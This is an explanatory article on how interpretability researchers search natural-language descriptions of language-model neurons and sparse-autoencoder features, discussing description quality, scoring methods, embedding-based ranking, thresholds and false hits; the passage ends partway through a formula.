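# Searching neuron descriptions to find the units that matter for a concept

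## What a search over neuron descriptions is meant to find

A search over neuron descriptions lets a user find parts of a language model by typing a phrase. The search tool stores a short description of each of the model's internal units, usually written by another language model, and ranks the units by how closely their descriptions match the phrase. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, use these searches to find units that may cause a model's behaviour, and sometimes edit those units to change it.

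Suppose a user searches for "bible verses" and gets back twenty neurons, with descriptions such as "references to scripture" and "chapter and verse numbers". Although every description relates to the Bible, whether these are the right neurons depends on what the user wants. One user may want to know which neurons become active while the model processes a psalm. Another may want to change the model's answers, as researchers at the lab Transluce did when they switched off Bible-related neurons. The same twenty neurons could help the first user but not the second.

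### Neurons, features and their descriptions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, or MLP, which transforms each token's numbers separately. The MLP multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to every entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) defines a neuron as a single column of the first matrix together with the nonlinear function, which produce one of the intermediate entries. The value of that entry at a token is the neuron's activation, and the paper defines the neuron as firing when its activation is positive.

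Newer models complicate the definition a little. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, the activation is a product, SiLU(w₁·z) × (w₂·z), where z is the input to the MLP, w₁ and w₂ are the neuron's two sets of weights, and SiLU is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into values near zero. The product is almost never exactly zero, so "fires" has to mean something like "goes past a threshold". It can also be strongly positive or strongly negative, so *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives separate descriptions for the two directions of every neuron in this model. One neuron's activation is most negative on passages about Portland and Puget Sound, and most positive on "east coast", "eastern sierra" and a timestamp in US Eastern time.

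A unit's exemplars are the passages on which it fires most strongly. An explainer model takes ten or twenty of them and generates a description of the unit. For one neuron whose exemplars were about Q-learning and off-policy training, it generated "Technical terms related to reinforcement learning", with a few sample words in brackets.

Many databases describe SAE features instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on a finished model's activity. It turns the activity x at one place in the model into a much longer code, f(x) = σ(W·x + b), and a second matrix rebuilds x from that code as closely as possible. The function σ and a penalty during training force nearly all entries of the code to zero. Each entry is one feature. The largest SAEs in *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a collection for Google's Gemma 3 models, have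 about a million entries, with training targets of between 10 and 150 active entries per token on average. Researchers don't choose the features in advance, so they have to work out what each one means from exemplars, as they do for neurons.

A search is needed because models have too many neurons to browse. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model by present standards, has 14,336 MLP neurons in each of 32 layers, or 458,752 in all. A human expert who wrote descriptions for Choi and colleagues took six hours to describe one direction each of 100 neurons. At that pace, describing one direction of every neuron would take about 27,500 hours, or nearly fourteen working years. Feature collections are even larger. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) contained more than 30 million features from over 400 autoencoders, though many of them probably overlap, and Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring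 models' internals, offers a search over 50 million units.

Finding the units for a concept is an older problem than these tools. In *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021) distinguish "concept search", which starts from a neuron and looks for what it has learned, from "neuron search", which starts from a concept and ranks the neurons. The neuron searches they survey compare activations on sentences with and without the concept to measure which neurons distinguish them. The builders of a description database instead run a concept search once on every unit and store the results as text. A later query compares text with text and does not need to run the model, so it takes little compute and lets the user ask about anything that has a name. But the search cannot recover anything the descriptions leave out.

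### Three things a hit can be

A unit on the list may be a hit in any of three senses. Its description may match the query, it may fire on text about the concept (a responsive unit), or changing its activation may change the model's behaviour on the concept in the way a description naming the concept would suggest (a causal unit). The search ranks units by their descriptions alone, but users mostly care whether a unit is responsive or causal, and they treat the description as evidence that it is.

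An invented case shows how far these can come apart. Imagine three neurons in a model that sometimes quotes scripture.

- The description of neuron A is "Bible verses". All its exemplars happened to come from one devotional website, and what sets the neuron off is that site's page header. On verses printed anywhere else it stays quiet, and switching it off changes nothing.
- Neuron B has the description "numbers separated by a colon". It fires on nearly every verse citation, and on clock times and football scores too. Switching it off also changes nothing, because other neurons carry the same information.
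- Neuron C has the description "formal lead-ins to a quotation". It is silent while the model reads verses. Raise its activation while the model is writing, though, and the model quotes scripture where it would otherwise have paraphrased.

A search for "bible verses" returns neuron A. It doesn't return B or C unless the list of results is very long, even though B is the neuron that responds to verses and C is the one to edit.

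Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, distinguish the information a model encodes from the information it uses, and they propose a different test for each. To test whether a neuron encodes years, they show the model years and other strings and watch the neuron's activation. To test whether the model uses the neuron for years, they give it a task that depends on the year, such as completing "The year after Y is". They run the model on 1950, say, and record the neuron's activation. Then they run it on 2001 and replace the neuron's activation with the recorded value. If this neuron carries the year, the answer should change from 2002 to 1951. If the answer stays at 2002, the model does not depend on the neuron for this task, though the neuron may still fire on every year in the corpus.

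Two simpler interventions are more common. Ablation sets a unit's activation to zero to see what the model does without it. Steering raises or lowers the activation to shift the output one way or the other. These interventions answer somewhat different questions, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), distinguishes them. A feature is necessary for a concept if ablating it removes the concept from the model's responses, sufficient if activating it alone produces the corresponding behaviour, and specific if its effects match only that concept. A unit can pass one of these tests and fail the others, so the claim that a neuron is causal is incomplete unless it names the intervention.

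Causal evidence does not establish what a unit means either. Some methods trace a prediction back to the neurons that contributed most to it, but Sajjad and colleagues point out that these methods do not show what concept those neurons have learned.

### Precision and recall at two levels

Two standard measures from information retrieval express how good a list is. Search precision is the share of retrieved units that are relevant, and search recall is the share of all relevant units that the search retrieves:

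search precision = relevant units retrieved ÷ units retrieved

search recall = relevant units retrieved ÷ relevant units in the model

Precision and recall both depend on which sense of "relevant" is used. Suppose the twenty neurons returned for "bible verses" all have fitting descriptions, twelve of them fire on verses, and one affects how the model quotes scripture. Precision is then 1.0, 0.6 or 0.05. If sixty neurons in the whole model fire on verses, recall for those neurons is 12 out of 60, or 0.2. With a list of twenty, it could not exceed a third. A longer list would raise that limit but usually lower precision. The search in this invented example would still do far better than chance, since twenty neurons drawn at random from 458,752 would include on average about 0.003 of the sixty.

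Recall is much harder to measure than precision, which requires testing only twenty units. Measuring recall requires counting the relevant units that the search missed, and that means testing the entire model by some method that does not use descriptions.

Huang and colleagues use "precision" and "recall" to measure how accurately one description fits one neuron. They treat the description as a set of strings. "Years between 2000 and 2003", for instance, stands for "2000", "2001", "2002" and "2003", along with longer phrases that pick out the same years. Precision is the share of those strings on which the neuron fires. Recall is the share of the neuron's activating strings that the description covers. If the neuron doesn't fire on "2001", precision falls, and if it fires on "pizza", recall falls. These measures count strings, whereas a search's precision and recall count units.

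Errors in the descriptions cause errors in the search. When a description has low precision, the neuron doesn't fire on much of what the description names, so a query for that concept returns a false hit, like neuron A. When a description has low recall, the neuron fires on things the description omits, so a query for one of those things misses the neuron. For example, a query for scripture misses neuron B if its description mentions colons but not scripture. The search can also fail with perfect descriptions if it matches the user's wording badly or cuts the list of results too short.

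Low description recall also causes a less obvious problem. While using Transluce's search interface, Choi and colleagues found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible. These neurons may still be useful to someone who only wants neurons that respond to the Bible, since responding to other text doesn't stop them from doing that. The extra responses matter much more to someone who wants to switch the neurons off, because the edit will also affect the unrelated text.

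### Units with several meanings, concepts with several units

Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are common and are called polysemantic. Barez and colleagues use the term only if a neuron is strongly active for two distinct concepts and intervening on it affects the model's behaviour on both. Many writers require only the first condition.

The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents far more concepts than it has dimensions. A space of d dimensions can hold only d directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold vastly more that are nearly at right angles. If each concept i has a direction φᵢ, the activity h at some point in the model is roughly the sum Σ αᵢφᵢ, where αᵢ is how strongly concept i is present. The overlaps between directions cause little interference as long as few concepts are present at once. Google DeepMind gives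 the example of the concept of relativity, which a model will use for a question about Einstein but probably not for one about omelettes.

In that sum, the activation of a single neuron j is hⱼ ≈ Σ αᵢφᵢⱼ. The neuron is polysemantic because its activation rises whenever any concept with a large entry φᵢⱼ is present. Each concept i is also spread over many neurons, because it contributes to every neuron where φᵢⱼ is not zero. On this account, both problems come from the same geometry.

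Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis and that polysemantic neurons do not prove it. They cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though there were enough neurons to represent each feature separately. For a search, the cause of polysemanticity matters less than its effect. Most methods produce a single description per neuron, and Feldhus and Kopf identify this as the point where the methods have difficulty with polysemantic neurons. A phrase that has to cover all of a neuron's meanings either becomes vague or omits some of them.

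SAE features are largely meant to get around this, and many do have a more uniform meaning than neurons. But an autoencoder can still spread a concept over several features. It may learn several features for nearly the same thing. A larger autoencoder may split a feature that a smaller one kept whole, so that "bank" becomes "investment bank" and "river bank". A specific feature may also absorb part of a general one. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a feature for words starting with S doesn't fire on "short" because a feature for the word "short" fires instead. Different layers can also have features for the same concept. When McDougall and colleagues tried to build a multi-layer model by joining features from separate layers, they kept picking features that represented more or less the same concept, and had to devise a procedure to filter them out. They also describe the opposite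 problem, where a single feature is distributed over several layers and an autoencoder trained on one layer captures only part of it.

There may be no definite number of "Bible neurons" for a search to find. Sajjad and colleagues distinguish focused neurons, which each learn a single concept on their own, from group neurons, which represent a concept only in combination. The number of neurons a study reports also depends partly on its method. A common technique trains a simple classifier to detect the concept from the activations, then selects the neurons with the largest weights. One standard penalty on those weights drives most of them to zero and leaves a few focused neurons, while another spreads the weight over whole groups. In the example above, a different procedure might give several hundred neurons instead of sixty.

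Causal relevance is also harder to judge when neurons work in groups. If five neurons carry the same information, ablating any one of them may change nothing, so a test of single neurons would reject all five, even though ablating them together might change the model's answer completely. Testing every combination is impractical because the number of combinations doubles with each added neuron. In practice, a user who edits the model after a search often ablates the whole retrieved set at once, which can have a strong effect even when no neuron in the set would pass the test alone.

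## How descriptions are written, indexed and matched to a query

Search results depend mostly on how the database's builders generated the descriptions, scored them and turned them into vectors before the user typed a query.

### Writing a description from exemplars

Transluce and Neuronpedia both build on a method from OpenAI. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) set out to describe the 307,200 MLP neurons of a subject model, GPT-2 XL. They used GPT-4 both as the explainer, which writes each description, and as the simulator, which tests it.

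*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) explains how OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe neurons in GPT-2 XL. The OpenAI team ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 XL and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. For each neuron, they picked the five excerpts with the highest activation on any single token. They gave GPT-4 these excerpts as a long list of tokens, each paired with its activation, and GPT-4 replied with a short phrase describing the neuron. Each description was therefore based on about 320 of the 3.84 million tokens.

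The layout of that list can affect the quality of the descriptions. Putting a number after every token breaks up the text and makes the prompt about four times as long as the excerpts. Lee and colleagues compared this layout with four simpler ones, including one that shows the plain excerpt followed by a list of its most strongly activating tokens. Five of the paper's authors then rated the descriptions from 1 to 5 without knowing which layout had produced them. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the plain-excerpt layout averaged 4.31 and the original 3.49. With GPT-4 the averages were almost the same (4.40 and 4.37), so layout seems to matter less with a stronger explainer.

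Another common layout marks the strongly activating tokens inside the running text. In an example from EleutherAI, a research group whose software generates descriptions for Neuronpedia, the explainer receives sentences with the idioms "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye" in double angle brackets. EleutherAI also tried having the explainer reason step by step before answering. When Choi and colleagues at Transluce tried this, the descriptions scored lower, perhaps because they became less varied.

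### Scoring a description by simulation

An explainer will write a description even for passages with nothing in common, so each description needs a test. The simulator reads the description and a new passage, without seeing the true activations, and predicts a number from 0 to 10 for every token. One of Transluce's examples pairs a description about deadlines for submissions or applications with the sentence "Submissions are due September 1st". The simulator predicts eight numbers for this sentence, one per token, and should presumably put the high ones on the date and the word "due".

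A simulator that works from a prompt assigns a probability to each of the numbers from 0 to 10, and its prediction at token t is their weighted average:

sₜ = Σ n · Pₜ(n), for n from 0 to 10

The description's score is the Pearson correlation between these predictions and the true activations aₜ over all tokens in the test passages:

r = Σ (sₜ − s̄)(aₜ − ā) ÷ √[ Σ (sₜ − s̄)² · Σ (aₜ − ā)² ]

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the activations, and a score of 0 means they have no linear relation.

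Most of the GPT-2 XL descriptions scored poorly, with an average of 0.151. In its summary of the work, OpenAI reports that just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the total, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, and that most of these neurons are not very interesting. People wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did.

The choice of test passages affects the score. In their course notes *Automated Interpretability*, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) point out that neurons fire so rarely that a random sample of text represents their activations poorly. Bills and colleagues therefore also tested descriptions on a mixture of random passages and passages where the neuron fires strongly. This tests whether a description fits the neuron's strongest activations and whether it wrongly predicts activity elsewhere, but the mixture contains little moderate activity.

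Correlation tests only whether a description predicts when the neuron fires. Bills and colleagues also devised a more demanding test, which feeds the simulator's predictions back into the subject model in place of the neuron's real activations and measures how much the model's output changes:

ablation score = 1 − (change in output with predicted activations ÷ change in output with the neuron held at its mean)

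Both changes are average Jensen–Shannon divergences between the altered model's next-token predictions and the original model's. This divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. A score of 1 means the model behaves as if the neuron were still working normally, and a score of 0 means the description is no better than a constant. This test takes a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy.

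A description that passes either test may still leave out what the neuron does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It might be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or counting sentences. "Full stops" is an accurate description in both cases, but a search for "capitalisation" would probably miss the neuron even if it signals capital letters.

### Transluce's database

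Choi and colleagues applied this basic design to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but changed nearly every part of it. They combined a million chatbot conversations with a ten-billion-token sample of web text, cut into passages of at most 95 tokens, and divided the collection into three equal parts. They took exemplars from one part, used another to choose between candidate descriptions, and kept the last for testing.

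The most effective change was to write many descriptions and keep the best. The explainer made 25 attempts at each direction of each neuron, with a different selection of ten to twenty exemplars each time. Neuron 8883 in layer 31 shows why this helps. Its exemplars include a legal notice in capital letters, a Russian answer about data sets, an entry from a bug tracker and an Italian sentence about black holes. Here are five of the candidate descriptions, slightly shortened, with their scores:

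| Candidate description | Score |
|---|---|
| word fragments "ab", "stab", "LAB", "CAB" | 0.86 |
| tokens with specific capitalized letters | 0.28 |
| mentions of stability, reliability or quality | 0.08 |
| specific delimited terms, particularly technical ones | 0.04 |
| technical information or official documentation | 0.01 |

With a single attempt, any of these might have gone into the database. If the last one had, a search for "official documents" could have returned a neuron that responds to the letters "ab".

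Scoring so many candidates with a large prompted simulator would have cost too much, so Choi and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict the activations directly. They tested each candidate on the 20 held-out passages where the neuron fired most strongly, plus five random passages to penalise descriptions that are too broad. They also trained the explainer, a version of GPT-4o-mini, on descriptions that had won earlier rounds. The database holds 917,504 descriptions, one for each direction of every neuron, and cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron.

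On 100 randomly chosen neurons, these descriptions scored 0.61 on average, against 0.55 for those of a human expert who could revise each attempt after seeing its score. When Choi and colleagues replaced their trained simulator with a larger model working from a prompt, the averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34. A correlation of 0.61 accounts for about 37% of the variation in activations, and one of 0.38 for about 14%. The automatic descriptions scored higher with both simulators, but the scores depended heavily on which simulator was used, so it makes little sense to compare scores from databases that used different ones. Choi and colleagues also warn that a trained simulator may pick up links between wording and activations that a human reader would not see in the description.

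Description quality also varies by layer within the database. The average score falls from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rises again, so a search hit from around layer 11 usually has a weaker description than one from the first or last layers.

The exemplars show only the strongest activations, which is a more serious limitation for anyone searching for causal units. Choi and colleagues found that the neurons contributing most to a behaviour often had activations below that range, on text that the neurons' descriptions might not cover. Their early steering experiments also showed that a description needs to be right about related contexts in which the neuron does not fire. Five random passages seldom test this. For example, if a neuron fires on psalms but not on the rest of the Bible, a random web page will rarely show that "Bible verses" is too broad.

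### From descriptions to a ranked list

To make the descriptions searchable, the builder runs each one through an embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into vectors that point in similar directions. OpenAI's team embedded every neuron's description in 2023 for another purpose. They clustered the vectors and asked GPT-4 to name each cluster, according to a passage from their paper that Willison (2023) quotes in *9th May 2023*. The only extra step for a search is to embed the user's query with the same model.

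Let ℓⱼ be the description of unit j, q the query and φ the embedding model. The builder computes vⱼ = φ(ℓⱼ) once and stores it. When a query arrives, the tool computes u = φ(q) and then the cosine similarity of u with every stored vector:

s(q, j) = (u · vⱼ) ÷ (‖u‖ ‖vⱼ‖)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. Dividing by their lengths makes the result depend only on the angle between them, so it is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The tool sorts the units by this number and returns the k highest. Some tools instead return every unit above a threshold τ.

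The formula uses neither the unit's activations nor the quality of its description. Two units with the same description therefore get the same similarity to every query, even if one description scored 0.86 in simulation and the other 0.04. A builder who wants quality to count has to remove poor descriptions first or include the simulation scores in the ranking.

Monitor, Transluce's interface for inspecting and editing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, embeds queries and descriptions with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and searches all 917,504 descriptions. It takes the 500 best matches to weaken a concept and the 50 best to strengthen one. The difference may be due to redundancy among neurons. Switching off a few of the neurons for a concept may change little, but strengthening a few may be enough to bring the concept into the output, and strengthening hundreds could easily garble the text.

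Even 500 matches are only about one in 1,800 descriptions. They may come from fewer than 500 neurons, because a query can match both directions of the same neuron. Monitor also has a classifier that hides uninteresting descriptions, which makes the display easier to read but can also hide units that a user wants to find.

Neuronpedia covers many models and many sets of units. Its *Llama3.1-8B* page has a "Search Explanations" box. Users can search the whole site or only one release, one model or particular sets of features. In *New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast*, the site's creator, Johnny Lin (2025), describes this tool as a search through all the automatically written labels, and distinguishes it from two others that run the user's own text through the model. The search ranks labels by similarity of meaning. Anyone who runs a private copy of the site needs an OpenAI key for this feature,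 according to project documentation that Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, reproduces.

Neuronpedia's descriptions come from several explainers and several prompts. GPT-4 Turbo, given the OpenAI prompt (documented in Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair*), described one feature as "terms and contexts related to small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) or businesses". The site's own prompt (documented in Neuronpedia's *np_max-act*) forces shorter answers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash used it to describe one feature with the single word "Bro". The passage shown with that description begins with the name Brooks Kubik, so the feature may well respond to the first letters of "Brooks", but an embedding model receives only "Bro" and will probably place it near "dude" and "mate". Because descriptions on the site differ in length and style as well as content, a unit's rank can depend partly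 on which prompt its explainer received.

Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) connected EasySteer, a system for editing models as they run, to Neuronpedia's database of SAE features. The user describes a concept in ordinary words, the system searches the feature descriptions by meaning, and the user reads the results and picks one feature j. EasySteer then takes that feature's column of the autoencoder's decoder, the matrix that rebuilds the model's activity from the features, and uses it as a steering vector v. At each chosen position, it replaces the model's activity h with h + αv, where the number α sets the strength and a negative α suppresses the concept.

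EasySteer needs one good feature near the top of the list, and the user can skip the bad ones. Monitor edits the whole retrieved set of 500, including any false hits.

### Matching by keyword or by a language model

An older way to search text is to look for words. Transluce's researchers searched their database using a regular expression (a text pattern) that matched any description containing a word from a list of Bible-related words. It matched 3,990 descriptions, about one in 230. They acknowledge that some were false hits and that the pattern missed other relevant descriptions.

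Both kinds of error are hard to avoid. Several books of the Bible, such as Job, Mark and Acts, have names that are also ordinary words. A pattern with "verse" in it also matches "universe" unless it is limited to whole words. A pattern that leaves such words out misses a description like "chapter and verse numbers", which an embedding model would probably place close to "Bible". Still, keyword search has two advantages. Anyone can see why a description matched, and the list is empty if nothing matches.

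If all 3,990 descriptions were relevant, Monitor's limit of 500 would allow a list to include at most about an eighth of them. The pattern misses some relevant descriptions and matches some irrelevant ones, so the real number could be higher or lower, but it would have to be far lower for a list of 500 to include them all.

A third option is to have a language model read the descriptions and decide which ones fit. It can follow instructions that are hard to express as a single vector, such as "include scripture, but leave out church buildings and clergy". It could also return nothing when nothing fits. The drawback is cost. Transluce's descriptions average about 26 tokens each, based on the number of tokens it paid for, so the full list is nearly 24 million tokens long. Reading it once would have cost around seven dollars at the average price per token that Transluce paid in 2024. Models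 are cheaper now, but the model has to reread the full list for every query, while an embedding index needs only a new vector for the query.

It is more practical for the language model to read only a shortlist produced by the embeddings. Five hundred of Transluce's descriptions come to about 13,000 tokens, which fits in one prompt. The language model can remove many of the poor matches, but it cannot restore a unit that the embeddings ranked 501st. It also depends on the descriptions as much as the embedding search does, so it would accept "official documentation" as the description of the "ab" neuron. For the related task of matching features between layers, *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) reports better results from comparing the contexts in which features fire than from asking a language model.

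### Choosing k or a threshold

Few published rankings include every similarity score. Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) provide complete rankings for nine school and university subjects in *The Birth of Knowledge*. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 512 features on the activity of Pythia-12B, an open language model, while it read exam questions. A language model labelled each feature from ten exemplars. Sawmya and colleagues then embedded the labels and subject names with a small open embedding model, all-mpnet-base-v2, and kept every feature whose label had a cosine similarity of at least 0.3 with the subject name.

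One feature has the label "Natural Phenomena and Processes", which could describe most of science. It appears in four of the nine lists:

| Query | Similarity | Rank | Features above 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.377 | 1st | 7 |
| Chemistry | 0.385 | 3rd | 5 |
| Physics | 0.368 | 6th | 17 |
| Mathematics | 0.316 | 10th | 14 |

The vague label's similarities to the three sciences lie within 0.017 of each other, but its ranks range from first to sixth. Although it is slightly closer to "Chemistry" than to "Biology", it ranks lower in chemistry because "Paper-related Chemistry" (0.491) and "Iron and Silver Chemistry" (0.406) score higher. No biology label contains the word "biology", so the vague label ranks first there, just ahead of "Genetic Variation Source" (0.366). "Fatty Acid Transport", which is plainly about biology, ranks last of the seven at 0.302. A user who took only the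 best match for biology would get a feature that fits physics almost as well.

Sawmya and colleagues had already removed the weaker labels before the search, but their filter was easier on broad labels than on narrow ones. They tested each label on ten new questions, five on which the feature fired and five on which it was silent. A language model judged which questions the label fitted, and they kept the label if its F1 score was above 0.9. F1 combines precision and recall:

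F1 = 2·TP ÷ (2·TP + FP + FN)

TP counts the questions on which the feature fired and the label fitted, FP those where the label fitted but the feature did not fire, and FN those where the feature fired but the label did not fit. One false positive gives 10/11, or 0.91, which passes, while one false negative gives 8/9, or 0.89, which fails. A label could therefore pass if it was too broad for one of the five questions on which the feature did not fire, but not if it was too narrow for any question on which the feature fired. "Natural Phenomena and Processes", "Human-related Processes" and "Comparative Analysis" each score 0.91, and "Fatty Acid Transport" scores 1.00.

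The history list shows what happens when the database has no good match. None of its three labels, "Social Dynamics and Influence" (0.387), "Comparative Analysis" (0.322) and "Ethical and Cultural Positions" (0.320), mentions history. A fixed k of 5 would have added two more labels with lower similarities, because a fixed k always returns k units, however poor the match. In a database of 917,504 descriptions, a query for something the model has no neurons for would still return 500 of them, and many might look loosely related.

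Such a list can mislead later analysis. Sawmya and colleagues then traced when the features for each subject first become active during the model's training, and they report history as one of the subjects that appear late. But the three features they traced for history represent social dynamics, comparison, and ethical or cultural positions.

With a threshold, a search can return an empty list, which would have been a better answer for history. But that would require a threshold above 0.387, which would also remove all seven biology features. A separate threshold for each subject would not solve the problem either, because some bad matches score higher than good ones in the same list, and any threshold that keeps the good ones keeps those bad ones too. For economics, "Environmental Ethics" (0.405) ranks above "Cost and Tax Analysis" (0.348). For law, "Logical and Mathematical Concepts" (0.311)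 ranks above "Congressional Powers and Limitations" (0.304).

Thresholds do not transfer between embedding models either. Lee and colleagues used an older OpenAI model, AdaV2, to compare new descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons with the ones OpenAI had published. For the thousand best-explained neurons, the average similarity was between 0.88 and 0.90, depending on the prompt. For randomly chosen neurons it was still between 0.82 and 0.85, although descriptions of such neurons predicted activations poorly, with simulation scores of around 0.1. Some of this similarity is expected, since both descriptions in each pair were of the same neuron. But the averages for the two groups differ by less than 0.1, and a threshold of 0.3 would probably have excluded nothing. With all-mpnet-base-v2, the best match for mathematics, "Mathematical Problem Solving", scores only 0.707. Anyone who sets a threshold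 has to calibrate it for their embedding model and descriptions by running sample queries and checking which of the retrieved units are relevant.

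## False hits: retrieved units that do not respond to the concept

Even a search that matches the user's wording perfectly can return false hits, because some neuron descriptions are wrong. The number of false hits depends on how often descriptions are wrong and how rare the concept's units are in the model.

### Checking descriptions against new sentences

Huang and colleagues tested descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons directly. They drew 300 neurons at random from those that seemed best explained, whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8 in GPT-4's simulation. They counted about 1,700 such neurons, somewhat more than OpenAI reported in its summary.

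Huang and colleagues built two sets of test sentences for each neuron. For the first, which tests the description's precision, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases covered by the description and wrote a sentence around each one. For "color-related words", these included sentences with "violet" and "magenta". For the second, which tests recall, they searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron fires, then asked GPT-3.5 whether each activating word or phrase fell under the description. GPT-3.5 judges spelling poorly because it doesn't process text letter by letter, so they used a program to check descriptions about spelling. They also checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95% of them valid, and removed the invalid and ambiguous ones.

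Huang and colleagues counted a neuron as firing on a word or phrase if it fired on any of its tokens. On average, the descriptions had a precision of 0.64, a recall of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.56. When they paired the descriptions with random neurons, F1 was 0.00, so the descriptions did contain real information. But even though these were the top 0.6% of descriptions by GPT-4's own scoring, more than a third of the words and phrases that fit a description did not activate its neuron.

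A precision of 0.64 could mean that every neuron fires on about two thirds of what its description names, or that about two thirds of the neurons fire on all of it and the rest on none, so the share of false hits is not necessarily 36%. The published examples show many partial failures. A neuron described as responding to four-digit years fired on "1959" but not on "2003", and one described as responding to reflexive pronouns fired on "themselves" but not on "herself". Whether such a neuron is a false hit depends on how much of the concept the user needs it to cover.

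Some failures follow a pattern that the description does not capture. One neuron had the description "days of the week", but it also fired consistently on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and the days that did not activate it had no "on" before them. It seems to respond to things that can follow "on", of which days of the week are a common case. Another neuron, described as responding to small or minor changes, fired about as strongly on "drastic" and "major", so a search for "minor changes" would return a neuron that responds to both the concept and its opposite.

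Descriptions of a word's form had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the others. A search for a spelling pattern may therefore return fewer false hits than a search for a topic.

Among the 300 neurons, the simulation score did not help to tell good descriptions from bad ones. Its correlation with F1 was −0.1. But all 300 scored between 0.8 and 1, so this correlation is weak evidence about the full range. Although a score of 0.9 was no better evidence than 0.8, it may still be better evidence than 0.1.

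### Why a high score can hide a wrong description

Huang and colleagues explain this with an invented neuron that fires only on "2000" and has the description "year 2000 and 2001". Half of the description is wrong, so its precision is 0.5. GPT-4's score comes from ten passages, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. The first five all contain "2000", and the simulator predicts them correctly. The error can show up only if "2001" appears in one of the random passages. If a share q of all passages contain "2001", the probability of this is

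1 − (1 − q)⁵ ≈ 5q

If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the probability is about 0.5%, and the wrong description can get a perfect score the other 99.5% of the time. Huang and colleagues' own test would catch the error, because it uses sentences that fit the description, and half of them would contain "2001".

The same thing can happen with SAE features. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a feature that fires on "Tom", but only after "Hello". If the data contain "Tom" only in that position, the explainer will probably leave out the condition, and the scoring passages will not reveal the omission. In an informal check, the team asked language models to turn the descriptions of some of their features into text patterns, then compared the patterns with the features' activations. About half of the descriptions were almost perfect,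 with F1 above 99.5%. The rest covered the text that the feature fired on but also, to varying degrees, text that it did not fire on, which is the kind of error that produces false hits.

Catching such errors requires hard negatives, passages that are close to the concept but should not activate the unit. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, treats every description as a hypothesis to test on both hard negatives and new positive examples.

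Another reason to be careful with scores is that a rule might do well while ignoring the description, a possibility Chen (2026) examined in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*. Neuronpedia stores the results of a test called fuzzing, in which a language model is given a description and a passage with some tokens marked, then judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. In passages where the feature fires, the marks show where it fires most strongly. In the other passages, a program places the marks, and it marks more tokens, an average of 3.6 against 1.9 in runs on 500 features of GPT-2 small. A rule could therefore do well on this test just by counting marks.

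Chen measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct answers on each kind of passage. Guessing scores 0.5. The language models scored 0.838, and a counting rule that knew how many marks the program used scored 0.969. On 500 further features, another rule that used only the marks scored 0.902, and the language models scored 0.844.

The language models were not necessarily counting marks. When Chen rebuilt the passages so that the marks no longer revealed the answer, the score of one of the two models, Llama 3.1 70B, changed by only 0.001. But a score of 0.84 is less impressive if a rule that doesn't use the description can beat it. Chen also found evidence that the descriptions contain information. In a simulation test on newly cut passages, the commercial model Jev reached a correlation of 0.331 using the real descriptions and only 0.013 using shuffled ones. Chen concludes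 that the level of a score is weak evidence about the description, but does not claim that published rankings of features are wrong.

### Newer measurements

GPT-2 XL dates from 2019 and its descriptions from 2023, so Huang and colleagues' figures are too old to estimate the accuracy of a current database. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tested descriptions from both Neuronpedia and Transluce on four measures. Three concern what a unit responds to, and the fourth concerns steering.

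*Clarity* starts from the description, as a search does. A language model writes texts that express the described concept, and the test compares the unit's activations on these texts with its activations on ordinary sentences. If a is the activation on a random concept text and b the activation on a random ordinary sentence, then

clarity = |2 · P(a > b) − 1|

Clarity is 0 if the unit does not distinguish the two kinds of text and 1 if it separates them completely. At a clarity of 0.43, the unit ranks a pair of texts, one of each kind, in the same order about 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

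*Responsiveness* applies the same formula to natural text. Puri and colleagues sample sentences at different levels of the unit's activation, and a language model judges whether each one expresses the concept.

*Purity* uses the same judged sentences to measure whether the unit's strongest activations belong to the concept alone. The test ranks the sentences by activation and calculates the average precision:

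purity = Σ (rⱼ − rⱼ₋₁) · pⱼ

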